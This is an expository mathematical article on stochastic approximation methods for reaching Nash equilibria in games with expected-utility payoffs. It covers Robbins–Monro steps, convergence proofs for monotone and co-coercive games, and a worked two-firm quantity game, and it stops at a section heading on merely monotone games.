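# Stochastic approximation methods for finding equilibria in games with expected-utility payoffs

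## Games with random payoffs and the method of Robbins and Monro

Stochastic approximation is a family of iterative methods for finding the zero of a function that can be observed only with random error. The function is an expected value, and the method moves its current guess a small distance in response to each observation, usually with steps that shrink over time. *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) introduced the idea for problems in statistics. A similar difficulty arises in many games, where a player's payoff depends on chance as well as on everyone's actions. For example, a firm whose market demand shifts from week to week cares about its expected profit but sees only this week's profit. Whether players who adjust a little after each noisy result reach an equilibrium depends on the game, on what the players can see, and on what kind of convergence is meant.

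### The game and its equilibrium

An expected-payoff game, also called a stochastic Nash game, has a finite number of players. Player i picks an action x_i from a closed convex set, such as an interval of possible quantities, and the list of everyone's actions is the profile x. A state of the environment, ξ, is then drawn at random, and player i receives U_i(x, ξ). Player i maximises the average over states, u_i(x) = E[U_i(x, ξ)].

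The running example is two firms that sell the same good. Firm 1 sells x_1 units and firm 2 sells x_2, and each unit costs 1 to make. The price is 10 + ξ − x_1 − x_2, where ξ is a demand shock with mean zero and variance σ². Firm i's profit is therefore x_i(9 + ξ − x_1 − x_2). Since ξ has mean zero, the firm's expected profit is u_i(x) = x_i(9 − x_1 − x_2).

A Nash equilibrium is a profile x* from which no player can gain by deviating alone. We can find one using the payoff gradient v(x), the vector of derivatives of each player's expected payoff with respect to their own action. For the two firms, its entries are v_i = 9 − 2x_i − x_j, where j is the other firm, and both are zero at the equilibrium (3, 3). There, each firm sells 3 units at an expected price of 4 and earns 9 on average.

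Setting v to zero is not quite enough in general, because an equilibrium can sit on the edge of what is feasible. Suppose neither firm can make more than 2 units. The equilibrium is then (2, 2), where v_i = 9 − 4 − 2 = 3: both firms would like to expand and cannot. The condition that covers both cases is the variational inequality

⟨v(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for every feasible profile x,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up). In words, no feasible move away from x* goes along with the payoff gradient. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this, as Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher (2022) set out in *A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games*, and when each payoff is concave in the player's own action the converse holds too. Concavity together with closed and bounded action sets also guarantees that an equilibrium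 exists. Without concavity, a solution of the variational inequality may be only a critical point, where small deviations bring no first-order gain but a larger one might pay.

The engineering literature uses the opposite signs. For instance, in *A distributed adaptive steplength stochastic approximation method for monotone stochastic Nash Games*, Yousefian, Nedić and Shanbhag (2013) have players minimise expected costs, so their map F is −v and their inequality has ≥ in place of ≤.

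### The Robbins–Monro method

The original problem has one dimension and no opponents. An experimenter sets a level x and observes a response y, which is random with mean M(x). The function M is unknown, and the experimenter wants the level θ at which the mean response equals a target α. Robbins and Monro proposed the rule

x_{n+1} = x_n + γ_n(α − y_n).

The level decreases after a response above the target and increases after a response below it, by an amount proportional to the step size γ_n.

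Their own application was to estimate a quantile from yes-or-no data, such as the results of dose experiments. For example, an experimenter may want to find the dose to which 90% of animals respond, but can record only whether each animal responded (y = 1) or not (y = 0). With α = 0.9, a response lowers the next dose by 0.1γ_n and a non-response raises it by 0.9γ_n. The expected change is zero exactly at the dose where 90% of animals respond. The experimenter doesn't need a formula for the dose–response curve, but the curve must rise through the target.

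Why shrink the steps at all? Lai and Yuan (2021), in their review *Stochastic Approximation*, make the point with Newton's method, which divides each observation by the slope of M and takes the whole step. Every step then contains the current observation error divided by that slope. If the levels converged, the errors themselves would have to fade to zero, and independent errors with a fixed variance never do. So the method has to damp them, and two conditions on the step sizes say how much:

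Σγ_n² finite, and Σγ_n = ∞.

The condition on the squares limits the effect of the noise. If the errors are independent with variance σ², the total displacement they cause has variance σ²Σγ_n². With γ_n = 1/n that is about 1.64σ², and the variance added after round n tends to zero as n grows. The condition on the plain sum keeps the method from stopping before it reaches the root. Steps of 1/n² add up to only about 1.64, so if no observation ever differs from the target by more than 1, a method with these steps can never reach a root two units from its starting point. Steps of 1/n^p satisfy both conditions when ½ < p ≤ 1. Steps of 1/√n and constant steps fail the condition on the squares.

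Both conditions do visible work in the original proof. Write b_n for the mean squared distance E[(x_n − θ)²]. Substituting the rule gives

b_{n+1} = b_n + γ_n²e_n − 2γ_n d_n,

where e_n is the mean square of α − y_n and d_n = E[(x_n − θ)(M(x_n) − α)] measures the average pull towards the root. Robbins and Monro assumed bounded observations, so e_n is bounded and the terms γ_n²e_n have a finite sum. A mean square cannot fall below zero, so the terms γ_n d_n must have a finite sum as well, and b_n settles at some limit. If that limit were positive, the pull would stay strong enough for Σγ_n d_n to diverge. There is a wrinkle here: by round n the level may have wandered a distance proportional to γ_1 + … + γ_{n−1}, which weakens the lower bound on the pull. They therefore asked that Σγ_n/(γ_1 + … + γ_{n−1}) diverge. That looks stricter than Σγ_n = ∞, but by a classical theorem of Abel and Dini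 on series the two requirements are equivalent.

This argument establishes convergence in mean square. Blum (1954), in *Approximation Methods which Converge with Probability one*, proved convergence with probability one without requiring bounded observations. Dvoretzky (1956), in *On Stochastic Approximation*, obtained both kinds of convergence from a much more general theorem. Both let M grow no faster than linearly, and Dvoretzky gave an example in which M grows faster and the method fails. With M(x) = x|x|, whose root is 0, steps of 1/n, no noise, and a start at 3, the method goes to −6, then 12, then −36, and diverges because the observations grow faster than the steps shrink.

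Gradient play applies the Robbins–Monro rule to games. Each player i replaces α − y_n with a noisy estimate v̂_i of their own payoff gradient v_i, and all players update at the same time. Player i moves from x_i to x_i + γ_n v̂_i, or to the nearest feasible action if that point is not feasible. For example, suppose both firms start at 1 unit and the demand shock is +1, so the price is 9. A firm that knows the price drops by one for each extra unit can compute its estimate as price − 1 − x_i = 7, while the true value of v_i is 6. With a step size of 0.1, both firms move to 1.7 units.

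Robbins and Monro framed their problem as finding a zero of an expected value rather than a maximum. This suits games, because the players are also looking for a zero of an expected value. Each player's entry of v is the derivative of a different function, and in general no single function has v as its gradient, so the search can't generally be treated as maximizing one function.

The usual requirement is that the error in the estimate v̂ is martingale-difference noise, meaning that its expected value is zero given everything that has happened so far. Yousefian and colleagues assume this and also bound the error's variance. The simplest way to meet the requirement is to draw ξ independently each round from one fixed distribution, which makes the environment i.i.d.

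### Why expected utility suits the method

Because the players maximise an expectation, a single draw gives an unbiased estimate of expected utility. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) defines the expected utility of a gamble as Σp_k u(m_k), the sum of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The utility function u can be nonlinear in money, but the sum is linear in the probabilities, so the utility of one outcome drawn with those probabilities equals the expected utility on average. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 axioms, this linearity comes from independence, the condition that a preference between two lotteries does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

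A risk-averse firm can use gradient play as easily as a risk-neutral one. If firm 1 values profit m at w(m), where w is smooth and concave, the derivative of its realised utility with respect to x_1 is w′(profit) × (price − 1 − x_1). The firm can compute this from one week's price, and its mean is the derivative of expected utility. This assumes that the derivative and the expectation can be interchanged. Franci and Grammatico (2021) ensure this with smoothness and convexity assumptions in *Forward–Backward algorithms for stochastic Nash equilibrium seeking*. Risk aversion changes the game, so the firm's equilibrium quantity will generally differ from 3, but the method does not have to change.

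A firm that maximises mean profit minus λ times the variance of profit is in a different position. Writing π for profit, the variance is E[π²] − (E[π])², and the squared expectation is not linear in the probabilities. The gradient of the variance is

∇E[π²] − 2E[π]∇E[π],

and the last term is a product of two expectations. A firm that fills in both factors from the same draw gets 2π∇π − 2π∇π, which is zero every time. The true value for firm 1 is 2x_1σ². Its caution has dropped out of its own learning rule. If λσ² = 0.75 for both firms, the equilibrium of the mean-variance game is (2, 2), while firms that learn this way are using the estimates of risk-neutral firms and head for (3, 3). Smaller steps do not help, because the error has the wrong mean.

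A second draw solves this problem. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe the method for reinforcement learning in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* and call it double sampling. One set of samples estimates E[π], a separate set estimates its gradient, and the product of the two independent estimates has the right mean. They see no obstacle to this when a learner can generate as many samples as it wants. In a game this is harder, because both firms would have to keep their quantities fixed for two rounds to get two draws at the same profile.

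Other attitudes to risk cause the same problem. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) studies games between language-model policies in which players optimise risk measures instead of expectations. It notes that most such measures have no unbiased sample estimator, so gradient methods inherit a bias that does not vanish with the step size. The paper reduces this bias with a second, faster recursion that tracks it. Risk measures can also make a zero-sum game no longer zero-sum. If one side of a bet receives 0 or 1 with equal chance and the other side pays it, their expected payoffs sum to zero. But if each side considers only the worse half of its outcomes, the values are 0 and −1, which sum to −1.

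### What the players observe

With gradient feedback, a player receives an unbiased noisy estimate of their own payoff gradient. The two firms have such an estimate if they see the market price and know its slope. Neither needs to see the other's quantity, because the price reflects it.

A player may instead know the player's own payoff function and observe the opponents' actions. Firm 1, seeing x_2 and knowing average demand, can calculate its best reply, (9 − x_2)/2. The oldest learning rule of this type is fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponents' average past behaviour. Mertikopoulos and colleagues credit the rule to Brown and the proof that it converges in finite two-player zero-sum games to Robinson. In a finite game, a player chooses probabilities over actions, and the payoff gradient is the list of those actions' expected payoffs. A player who sees what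 the opponents did can work out what each available action would have earned that round. These payoffs are an unbiased estimate of the gradient, again because expected payoffs are linear in probabilities.

The least informative case is payoff-based feedback, or bandit feedback, where the player learns only the payoff it just received. For firm 1 this is a single profit figure. The term also implies that the player does not know the payoff formula, because a firm that knew how profit depends on price could divide by its quantity and recover the price. The player must therefore find the slope of its payoff by varying its own action while the others vary theirs.

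### What it means to converge

Almost-sure convergence means that, with probability 1, the actions approach x* and stay near it. Mean-square convergence means that E‖x_n − x*‖², the squared distance in round n averaged over many imagined runs, tends to zero. Neither implies the other. If a firm's distance from equilibrium is 1 with probability 1/n in round n and 0 otherwise, independently across rounds, the mean square is 1/n, which tends to zero, but with probability 1 the firm leaves equilibrium infinitely often. If the distance is instead n with probability 1/n² and 0 otherwise, then with probability 1 the firm leaves equilibrium only finitely many times, but the mean square is 1 in every round. Theorists value almost-sure convergence because a player experiences only one run. Either kind implies convergence in probability, meaning that the probability of a deviation larger than any given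 size tends to zero.

Convergence in distribution is a weaker condition, requiring only that the probability distribution of play settle down. Play itself may keep moving forever, as it typically does when the steps stay constant. The term is also used to describe the size of the remaining error. For the one-dimensional method with steps 1/(βn), where β is the slope of M at the root θ, Lai and Yuan report that √n(x_n − θ) approaches a normal distribution with variance σ²/β².

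Some theorems apply only to the time average of past actions. If two firms' quantities circle (3, 3) forever, their average converges to equilibrium, but the last iterate, which is the action currently played, does not. The average is enough for computing an equilibrium, but firms' profits depend on the quantities they actually bring to market.

### Classes of games

Most convergence theorems assume that the payoff gradient pushes play back towards equilibrium, and the classes of games differ in how strongly it does so. For two profiles x and x′, let Δx = x′ − x and Δv = v(x′) − v(x).

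| Class | Condition for all x and x′ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | ⟨Δv, Δx⟩ ≤ 0 | every game in the rows below |
| Strictly monotone | monotone, with equality only if x = x′ | one player with u = −x⁴/4 |
| Strongly monotone | ⟨Δv, Δx⟩ ≤ −μ‖Δx‖² for some μ > 0 | the two firms, μ = 1 |
| Merely monotone | monotone but not strictly | u_1 = x_1x_2 and u_2 = −x_1x_2 |
| Co-coercive | ⟨Δv, Δx⟩ ≤ −λ‖Δv‖² for some λ > 0 | u_1 = u_2 = −(x_1 + x_2 − 6)²/2, λ = ½ |

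For the two firms, the inner product is −(Δx_1² + Δx_2² + (Δx_1 + Δx_2)²). This is at most −‖Δx‖², with equality when one firm expands by as much as the other contracts, so the largest valid μ is 1.

If x* is an equilibrium of a strictly monotone game and x is any other profile, then ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ < ⟨v(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0. The payoff gradient at x thus points at least partly towards x*, which is what Robbins and Monro needed from M in one dimension. The equilibrium is also unique, because at a second equilibrium the same inner product would have to be zero or more. In the table's example that is monotone but not strictly monotone, v = (x_2, −x_1) and ⟨Δv, Δx⟩ is always zero, so the gradient is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium.

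Co-coercivity has no fixed place in this ranking because, as Franci and Grammatico point out, neither it nor strict monotonicity implies the other. In the table's co-coercive example, two players want their contributions to add up to 6. Every split of the 6 is an equilibrium, so the game is not strictly monotone, and by the definitions above it also counts as merely monotone. Conversely, u = −x⁴/4 on the whole line gives v = −x³, which is strictly monotone but too steep far from zero to be co-coercive. A strongly monotone game whose payoff gradient changes at a bounded rate is co-coercive; the game between the two firms is an example, with λ = ⅓.

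In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game is monotone if each player's payoff is concave in that player's own action, and strictly monotone if the concavity is strict. In a potential game, whenever one player changes action, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as a single function Φ, which is shared by all players. So v is the gradient of Φ, and the players are all climbing the same function. The game between the two firms has the potential Φ(x) = 9(x_1 + x_2) − x_1² − x_2² − x_1x_2, whose only peak is at (3, 3). But a potential game need not be monotone. If two players both receive x_1x_2 and choose actions between −1 and 1, the potential has peaks at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). There is a third equilibrium between them at (0, 0), where neither player can gain by moving alone.

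## Convergence of gradient play in strictly monotone and co-coercive games

In a strictly monotone game, the payoff gradient at every profile other than the equilibrium points at least partly towards the equilibrium. The standard convergence proof tracks the squared distance between current play and the equilibrium. In each round, the gradient lowers this squared distance by an amount proportional to the step size, and the noise raises it on average by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. As the step size shrinks, its square becomes negligible by comparison.

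### The projected rule and the Robbins–Siegmund lemma

Taken together, the players follow the rule

x_{n+1} = Π(x_n + γ_n(v(x_n) + w_n)),

where w_n is the error in their gradient estimates and Π, the projection, replaces an infeasible profile with the nearest feasible one. The proof uses two facts about projection. It never moves two points further apart, and it leaves an equilibrium in place: x* = Π(x* + γ_n v(x*)), which is the variational inequality in another form. For example, with the capacity limit of 2 units, a step of 0.1 takes the firms from the equilibrium (2, 2) to (2.3, 2.3), and the projection returns them to (2, 2).

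The probabilistic part of the argument is a lemma that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971. Let E_n denote the expected value given everything that happened before the shock of round n. Suppose that a_n, χ_n, η_n and θ_n are never negative, that their values are known before that shock, and that

E_n[a_{n+1}] ≤ (1 + χ_n)a_n + η_n − θ_n.

If Σχ_n and Ση_n are finite, then with probability 1 the sequence a_n converges to a finite limit and Σθ_n is finite.

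The argument is simplest when every χ_n is zero and the η_n are fixed numbers. By the inequality, the expected value of the total a_n + Σ_{k<n} θ_k + Σ_{k≥n} η_k in the next round is at most its current value. Since the total is also non-negative, it converges with probability 1 by the martingale convergence theorem. The sum of the remaining η's tends to zero, and the sum of the θ's converges because it never decreases and stays bounded, so a_n converges too. When the χ_n are not zero, dividing a_n by the product of the factors (1 + χ_k) for k < n removes them, and this product stays finite because Σχ_n is finite.

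### The proof

Let D_n = ‖x_n − x*‖² be the squared distance to the equilibrium. Since x_{n+1} and x* are both projections, and projection does not increase distances,

D_{n+1} ≤ ‖x_n − x* + γ_n(v(x_n) − v(x*) + w_n)‖².

Expanding the square gives

D_{n+1} ≤ D_n − 2γ_n q_n + 2γ_n⟨w_n, x_n − x*⟩ + γ_n²‖v(x_n) − v(x*) + w_n‖²,

where q_n = −⟨v(x_n) − v(x*), x_n − x*⟩ measures the pull towards the equilibrium. Monotonicity makes q_n non-negative.

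The next step is to take the expected value given the past. The profile x_n is already fixed at that point and w_n has conditional mean zero, so the term with ⟨w_n, x_n − x*⟩ vanishes. The last square splits into ‖v(x_n) − v(x*)‖² and the variance of the noise, again because the cross term has mean zero. Suppose that v is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, which means that ‖v(x) − v(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖, and that the conditional variance of the noise is at most ν². Then

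E_n[D_{n+1}] ≤ (1 + L²γ_n²)D_n + ν²γ_n² − 2γ_n q_n.

This has the form of the lemma, with χ_n = L²γ_n², η_n = ν²γ_n² and θ_n = 2γ_n q_n. Both χ_n and η_n have finite sums because Σγ_n² is finite. So with probability 1 the distance to equilibrium converges to some limit, and Σγ_n q_n is finite.

It remains to show that the limit is zero. Since Σγ_n = ∞ and Σγ_n q_n is finite, the pull q_n cannot stay above any positive number forever, so it tends to zero along a subsequence of rounds. The profiles in these rounds are bounded, so a further subsequence converges to a profile x̄, and by continuity ⟨v(x̄) − v(x*), x̄ − x*⟩ = 0. Strict monotonicity then implies x̄ = x*, so the distance tends to zero along this further subsequence. Since the distance converges over all rounds, its limit must be zero.

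Franci and Grammatico prove the theorem this way, but they skip the step that uses selected rounds and conclude directly from the lemma that q_n tends to zero. The lemma alone does not imply this, though the theorem is correct. They credit a similar 2010 result to Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag.

The noise must have conditional mean zero because an error with a persistent mean would leave a term proportional to γ_n at each step, and these terms sum to infinity. This happens when the mean-variance firms estimate both factors from the same draw. The proof does not require bounded variance. Franci and Grammatico assume only that Σγ_n²E_n‖w_n‖² is finite, so with steps of 1/n the variance could grow like √n.

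The Lipschitz condition rules out the runaway overshooting of Dvoretzky's example. Bounded action sets also rule it out, and then it is enough for v to be continuous. The players don't need to know L, since shrinking steps eventually become small enough for any L.

The proof compares v(x_n) only with v(x*), so Franci and Grammatico require strict monotonicity and the Lipschitz bound only between the equilibrium and other profiles, not between every pair. They note that when players have only partial information about the others' decisions, these properties may hold at the equilibrium but fail elsewhere.

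Strict monotonicity on its own gives no speed, because the pull may fade quickly near the equilibrium. In a strongly monotone game q_n is at least μD_n, and the inequality becomes a recursion for the mean squared distance. In the notation used here, Yousefian and colleagues state it as

E[D_{n+1}] ≤ (1 − 2μγ_n + L²γ_n²)E[D_n] + ν²γ_n².

### Four rounds with two firms

Firm 1 starts at 1 unit and firm 2 at 4, so the squared distance to the equilibrium (3, 3) is 4 + 1 = 5. The step sizes are 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, and the demand shocks are +2, −1, −3 and +1. In the first round the price is 10 + 2 − 5 = 7. Firm 1 estimates its gradient as 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 and firm 2 as 7 − 1 − 4 = 2, so they move to 1 + 5/4 = 2.25 and 4 + 2/4 = 4.5.

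| Round | Step | Shock | Price | Gradient estimates | New quantities | New squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | +2 | 7.00 | 5.00 and 2.00 | 2.250 and 4.500 | 2.813 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −1 | 2.25 | −1.00 and −3.25 | 2.050 and 3.850 | 1.625 |
| 3 | 1/6 | −3 | 1.10 | −1.95 and −3.75 | 1.725 and 3.225 | 1.676 |
| 4 | 1/7 | +1 | 6.05 | 3.325 and 1.825 | 2.200 and 3.486 | 0.876 |

In the third round the firms moved slightly away from equilibrium. They were already producing a little less than the equilibrium total of 6, and the bad shock made both cut output. This is consistent with the proof, which bounds only the expected distance. If the shocks have variance 4, the expected squared distance after round 3, given the starting quantities (2.05, 3.85), was 1.35, compared with 1.625 at the start of the round.

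The total and the difference of the two quantities behave very differently. Let s_n = x_1 + x_2 − 6 be the error in the total and d_n = x_1 − x_2 the difference, so that D_n = (s_n² + d_n²)/2. Adding and subtracting the two firms' rules gives

s_{n+1} = (1 − 3γ_n)s_n + 2γ_nξ_n and d_{n+1} = (1 − γ_n)d_n.

Both firms see the same price, so the shock moves them by the same amount and drops out of the difference. The difference shrinks steadily, from −3 to −1.29 over the four rounds, and would have done so under any shocks. All the noise goes into the total, where the pull is three times as strong. If no capacity limit interferes, the mean squared distance is exactly

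E[D_n] = (E[s_n²] + d_n²)/2, with E[s_{n+1}²] = (1 − 3γ_n)²E[s_n²] + 4σ²γ_n².

With σ² = 4 and the same steps, it falls from 5 to 3.06, 2.03, 1.45 and 1.10. After 100 rounds it is about 0.02, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.14 units.

The general recursion is much more pessimistic. With μ = 1, L = 3, ν² = 2σ² = 8 and a first step of 1/4, it allows the mean squared distance to rise from 5 to 5.8. It combines the weakest pull, which acts on the difference, with the largest overshoot, which occurs only in the total. This doesn't affect the limit, but the bound predicts the first rounds poorly.

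### Different step sizes for different players

This line of work is fairly recent compared with stochastic approximation itself. Jiang and Xu (2008), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to the Stochastic Variational Inequality Problem*, extended the method from equations and optimisation problems to variational inequalities whose map must be estimated by simulation. *A Proximal-Point Algorithm with Variable Sample-sizes (PPAWSS)* (2019) lists their scheme among the earliest of this kind and notes that it was for strongly monotone maps. Yousefian and colleagues found very little else on the subject when they surveyed the field in 2013.

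The proof above assumes that all players use the same step size, which competing firms have no obvious way to arrange. Yousefian and colleagues let player i use its own sequence γ_{n,i}. Every sequence must satisfy the two Robbins–Monro conditions, and there is a limit on how far the sequences may differ. If δ_n is the smallest step in round n and Γ_n the largest, they require

(Γ_n − δ_n)/δ_n ≤ β for some β < μ/L.

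For the two firms μ/L = 1/3, so if one firm's step is 0.1 the other's must stay below about 0.133.

The limit on β comes from the pull term. With unequal steps, each player's part of the inner product gets a different weight, and the weighted sum can push play away from equilibrium even though the unweighted sum pulls it in. Yousefian and colleagues split the weighted sum into δ_n times the full inner product and a remainder. The first part pulls play in by at least μδ_n D_n, and the remainder cancels at most βLδ_n D_n of that. The net pull is therefore at least (μ − βL)δ_n D_n, a bound that is positive exactly when β < μ/L.

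A game in which play tends strongly to rotate shows that convergence requires some limit on how the players' step sizes differ. Let u_1 = x_1x_2 − x_1²/20 and u_2 = −x_1x_2 − x_2²/20. The game is strongly monotone with μ = 0.1, and its only equilibrium is (0, 0). With equal small steps and no noise, play spirals inwards. Now suppose player 1 takes steps four times as large as player 2's whenever x_1 and x_2 have the same sign, and player 2 takes the larger steps whenever the signs differ. Each player then takes larger steps when its own action is moving away from zero, and the distance to equilibrium grows by about 60% every quarter-turn.

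The players' step sizes caused problems there because their ratio kept changing. If the ratio is constant, so that player i always uses the step size c_iγ_n, the limit is unnecessary. Measuring distance by Σ(x_i − x_i*)²/c_i cancels the unequal weights, and the original proof then holds for any positive c_i. For example, play still converges when one firm always adjusts ten times as fast as its rival.

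Yousefian and colleagues also propose a specific rule, because the Robbins–Monro conditions admit good and bad sequences alike. Player i updates its step by

γ_{n+1,i} = γ_{n,i}(1 − (c/r_i)γ_{n,i}),

where c is a common constant and each player picks r_i from a narrow range. They derived the rule by minimising an upper bound on the error. It keeps the ratios between players constant, but the players must agree on c and know μ, L, a bound on the noise and the size of the feasible set.

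A test on a bandwidth-sharing problem with five users compared the adaptive step-size rule with steps of θ/n, using 25 runs of 4,000 rounds in each of twelve settings. In one setting with a low congestion cost, θ = 0.1 left a mean squared error of 28.6, while θ = 10 brought it below 0.0001. In another, θ = 0.1 did better, with an error of about 0.000002 against 0.000016 for θ = 10. The adaptive rule's error stayed below 0.01 in every setting. All these step sequences satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem, so the error can still be large after thousands of rounds even when convergence is almost sure.

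### Games with many equilibria

*A regularized adaptive steplength stochastic approximation scheme for monotone stochastic variational inequalities* (Yousefian, Nedić and Shanbhag, 2011) notes that problems rarely satisfy strict or strong monotonicity. Monotonicity alone does not ensure that gradient play converges, because the pull toward equilibrium can be zero everywhere, and play then circles the equilibrium. Co-coercivity is a useful middle ground because it allows many equilibria but guarantees a pull toward equilibrium wherever the payoff gradient differs from its equilibrium value.

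Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, study such games when actions can be any real numbers or vectors. Their example has two players with

u_1 = −x_1²/2 − x_1x_2 and u_2 = −x_2²/2 − x_1x_2.

Both entries of v equal −(x_1 + x_2), as in the earlier contribution game but with a target of 0 instead of 6. Every profile with x_1 + x_2 = 0 is therefore an equilibrium, and λ is again ½. More generally, every potential game with a concave potential whose gradient is Lipschitz is co-coercive. In one such game, each player gains from their own activity, and all players share a cost that depends on total activity. Total activity is the same in every equilibrium, but its division among the players can differ.

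They let the noise grow with the actions, requiring only that

E_n‖w_n‖² ≤ σ²(1 + ‖x_n‖²).

Gradient noise can naturally grow with the actions when they are unbounded. For instance, if the interaction term in the example were (1 + ξ)x_1x_2, player 1's gradient error would be −ξx_2, whose variance grows with the square of x_2. Lin, Zhou, Mertikopoulos and Jordan's earlier last-iterate guarantees for gradient play in these games, from 2020, relied on noise that disappears as play approaches equilibrium, but noise from a demand shock does not disappear.

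The distance argument still works. Without constraints v is zero at an equilibrium x*, so co-coercivity makes the pull at least λ‖v(x_n)‖². For steps no larger than λ, Chandak and colleagues obtain

E_n[D_{n+1}] ≤ (1 + 2σ²γ_n²)D_n + σ²(1 + 2‖x*‖²)γ_n² − λγ_n‖v(x_n)‖².

The growing noise contributes to the factor multiplying D_n, which the Robbins–Siegmund lemma allows. The lemma implies that play stays bounded almost surely. Chandak and colleagues then use a limiting differential equation to prove that play converges almost surely to the set of equilibria.

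Their inequality in fact yields slightly more, namely convergence to a single equilibrium. By the lemma, Σγ_n‖v(x_n)‖² is finite, so some selected rounds approach a profile x̄ with v(x̄) = 0. The inequality holds for every equilibrium, so the distance to x̄ converges as well, and along the selected rounds it tends to zero. (Since x̄ depends on the run, a careful version first applies the lemma to countably many equilibria that come arbitrarily close to all the others.)

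The equilibrium that the players reach is random. In the example, the sum x_1 + x_2 is multiplied by 1 − 2γ_n each round, apart from noise, but only the noise changes the difference x_1 − x_2. Suppose the players are at (3, 1), the step is 1/4 and the errors are +1 and −1. The estimates are then −3 and −5, and play moves to (2.25, −0.25). The sum has fallen from 4 to 2, and the errors have raised the difference from 2 to 2.5. Because Σγ_n² is finite, later errors change the difference less and less, and it converges to a random value. If both players always had the same error, the difference would never change and their starting point would determine the equilibrium.

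For the speed of convergence, Chandak and colleagues bound E‖v(x_t)‖², the mean squared payoff gradient at the last iterate. Summing the distance inequality shows at once that this quantity is small on average over time. It could still be large in particular rounds, and the fresh noise makes it hard to rule that out. They get around this by defining a running average of the noise,

U_{t+1} = (1 − γ_t)U_t + γ_t w_t, with U_0 = 0,

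and following z_t = x_t − U_t instead of x_t. Substituting the rule for x_t gives z_{t+1} = z_t + γ_t(v(x_t) + U_t), in which the new error w_t has cancelled. The mean squared size of U_t is at most proportional to γ_t, so z_t stays close to actual play. And between any two rounds i < t, the mean squared gradient at z can rise by at most a constant times γ_i² + … + γ_{t−1}². A small time average then implies a small current value.

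With steps proportional to 1/t^b, the bound is of order 1/t^{2b−1} for b between ½ and ⅔, and 1/t^{1−b} for b between ⅔ and 1. The best choice is b = ⅔, where the bound is of order log(t)/t^{1/3}. This is the first last-iterate bound for co-coercive games with noise that does not vanish, but it is weak, because making a bound of order 1/t^{1/3} ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many rounds. In the example, the mean squared gradient falls much faster than the bound. It is proportional to the step size, so it is of order 1/t^{2/3} when b = ⅔.

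Instead of shrinking their steps, players can damp the noise by averaging more and more draws per round. Franci and Grammatico show that a small constant step then works in co-coercive games with bounded actions, but the number of draws has to grow slightly faster than the round number. This method suits a computer simulation better than a market, where the firms would have to hold their quantities for longer and longer between adjustments.

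### Approximate best responses

In gradient play, a player takes a small gradient step even if it could compute its best reply. *On Synchronous, Asynchronous, and Randomized Best-Response schemes for computing equilibria* (Lei, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2017) argues that selfish players might not follow such a rule, and studies schemes in which each player optimises against the others' latest actions. Each player's optimisation problem contains an expected value, so a finite number of draws cannot solve it exactly.

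In their scheme, player i aims in each round for the action that maximises

u_i(x_i, y_{−i}) − (κ/2)‖x_i − y_i‖²,

where y is the current profile and y_{−i} the other players' part of it. The second term, with κ > 0, penalises large changes. The solution is the player's proximal best response. To approximate it, the player runs a separate stochastic approximation with the opponents' actions held fixed, taking gradient steps of size 1/(κ(t + 1)). The mean squared error after t inner steps is at most a constant divided by t + 1. All players then move to their approximate solutions and the next round begins. The player has to evaluate gradients at actions that nobody is actually playing, so the scheme suits players who know their payoff function and can simulate the shocks.

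Convergence depends on how strongly players react to each other. Lei and colleagues collect the reactions in a matrix. If c_i is the smallest curvature of player i's payoff in its own action and k_ij is the largest effect of player j's action on player i's gradient, the matrix has κ/(κ + c_i) on the diagonal and k_ij/(κ + c_i) elsewhere. The condition is that its norm, a, is below 1. Exact proximal best responses then bring play closer to equilibrium by at least the factor a in every round. Approximate ones obey

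E_n[distance in round n + 1] ≤ a × (distance in round n) + √N α_n,

where N is the number of players and α_n bounds the root-mean-square error of each player's inner solution. If Σα_n is finite, play converges almost surely to the unique equilibrium.

For the two firms, c_i = 2 and k_ij = 1, so a = (κ + 1)/(κ + 2), which is ⅔ when κ = 1. Starting from (1, 4), exact proximal best responses lead to (2, 4) and then to (2.33, 3.67). Progress per round is fast, but if the permitted error is proportional to 0.8^n, the number of inner steps must grow by about 56% per round.

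The condition is stricter than strong monotonicity. With a third identical firm in the market, the game is still strongly monotone with μ = 1 and gradient play still converges, but the norm of the matrix is exactly 1 for every κ, so the condition fails. Plain best responses do not converge in this game. If each firm starts at 1 unit, each replies with (9 − 2)/2 = 3.5, then with (9 − 7)/2 = 1, and so on forever. With a penalty of κ = 1, the firms instead go from 1 to 2.67, 2.11 and 2.30, and converge to the equilibrium at 2.25. The theorem does not cover this convergence because the matrix contains only the size of each reaction, not its direction.

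A potential function can replace the contraction condition. In *Asynchronous Schemes for Stochastic and Misspecified Potential Games and Nonconvex Optimization*, Lei and Shanbhag (2017) have one randomly chosen player at a time compute an approximate proximal best response, possibly from outdated information about the others. The delays must be bounded, and longer delays require a larger penalty on changes in strategy. Each update then tends to raise the potential, apart from the errors in the approximate responses. A player needs somewhat more than k² inner steps for its k-th update to make these errors summable.

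They prove almost-sure convergence to a connected subset of the equilibria, assuming only that the action sets are bounded and that each player's payoff is concave in its own action and has a Lipschitz gradient. The potential need not be concave, so the theorem also covers games that are not monotone. In the earlier game where both players receive x_1x_2, the three equilibria are isolated points, so play must converge to one of them. The theorem does not determine which one, and it does not rule out (0, 0), which is not a local maximum of the potential.

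## Merely monotone games: why gradient play fails and how it is modified

In a merely monotone game, gradient steps can have no component towards equilibrium, even far from any equilibrium, so gradient play may circle forever. Small changes to the update rule restore convergence, but each requires more of the players.

### Circling in the bilinear game

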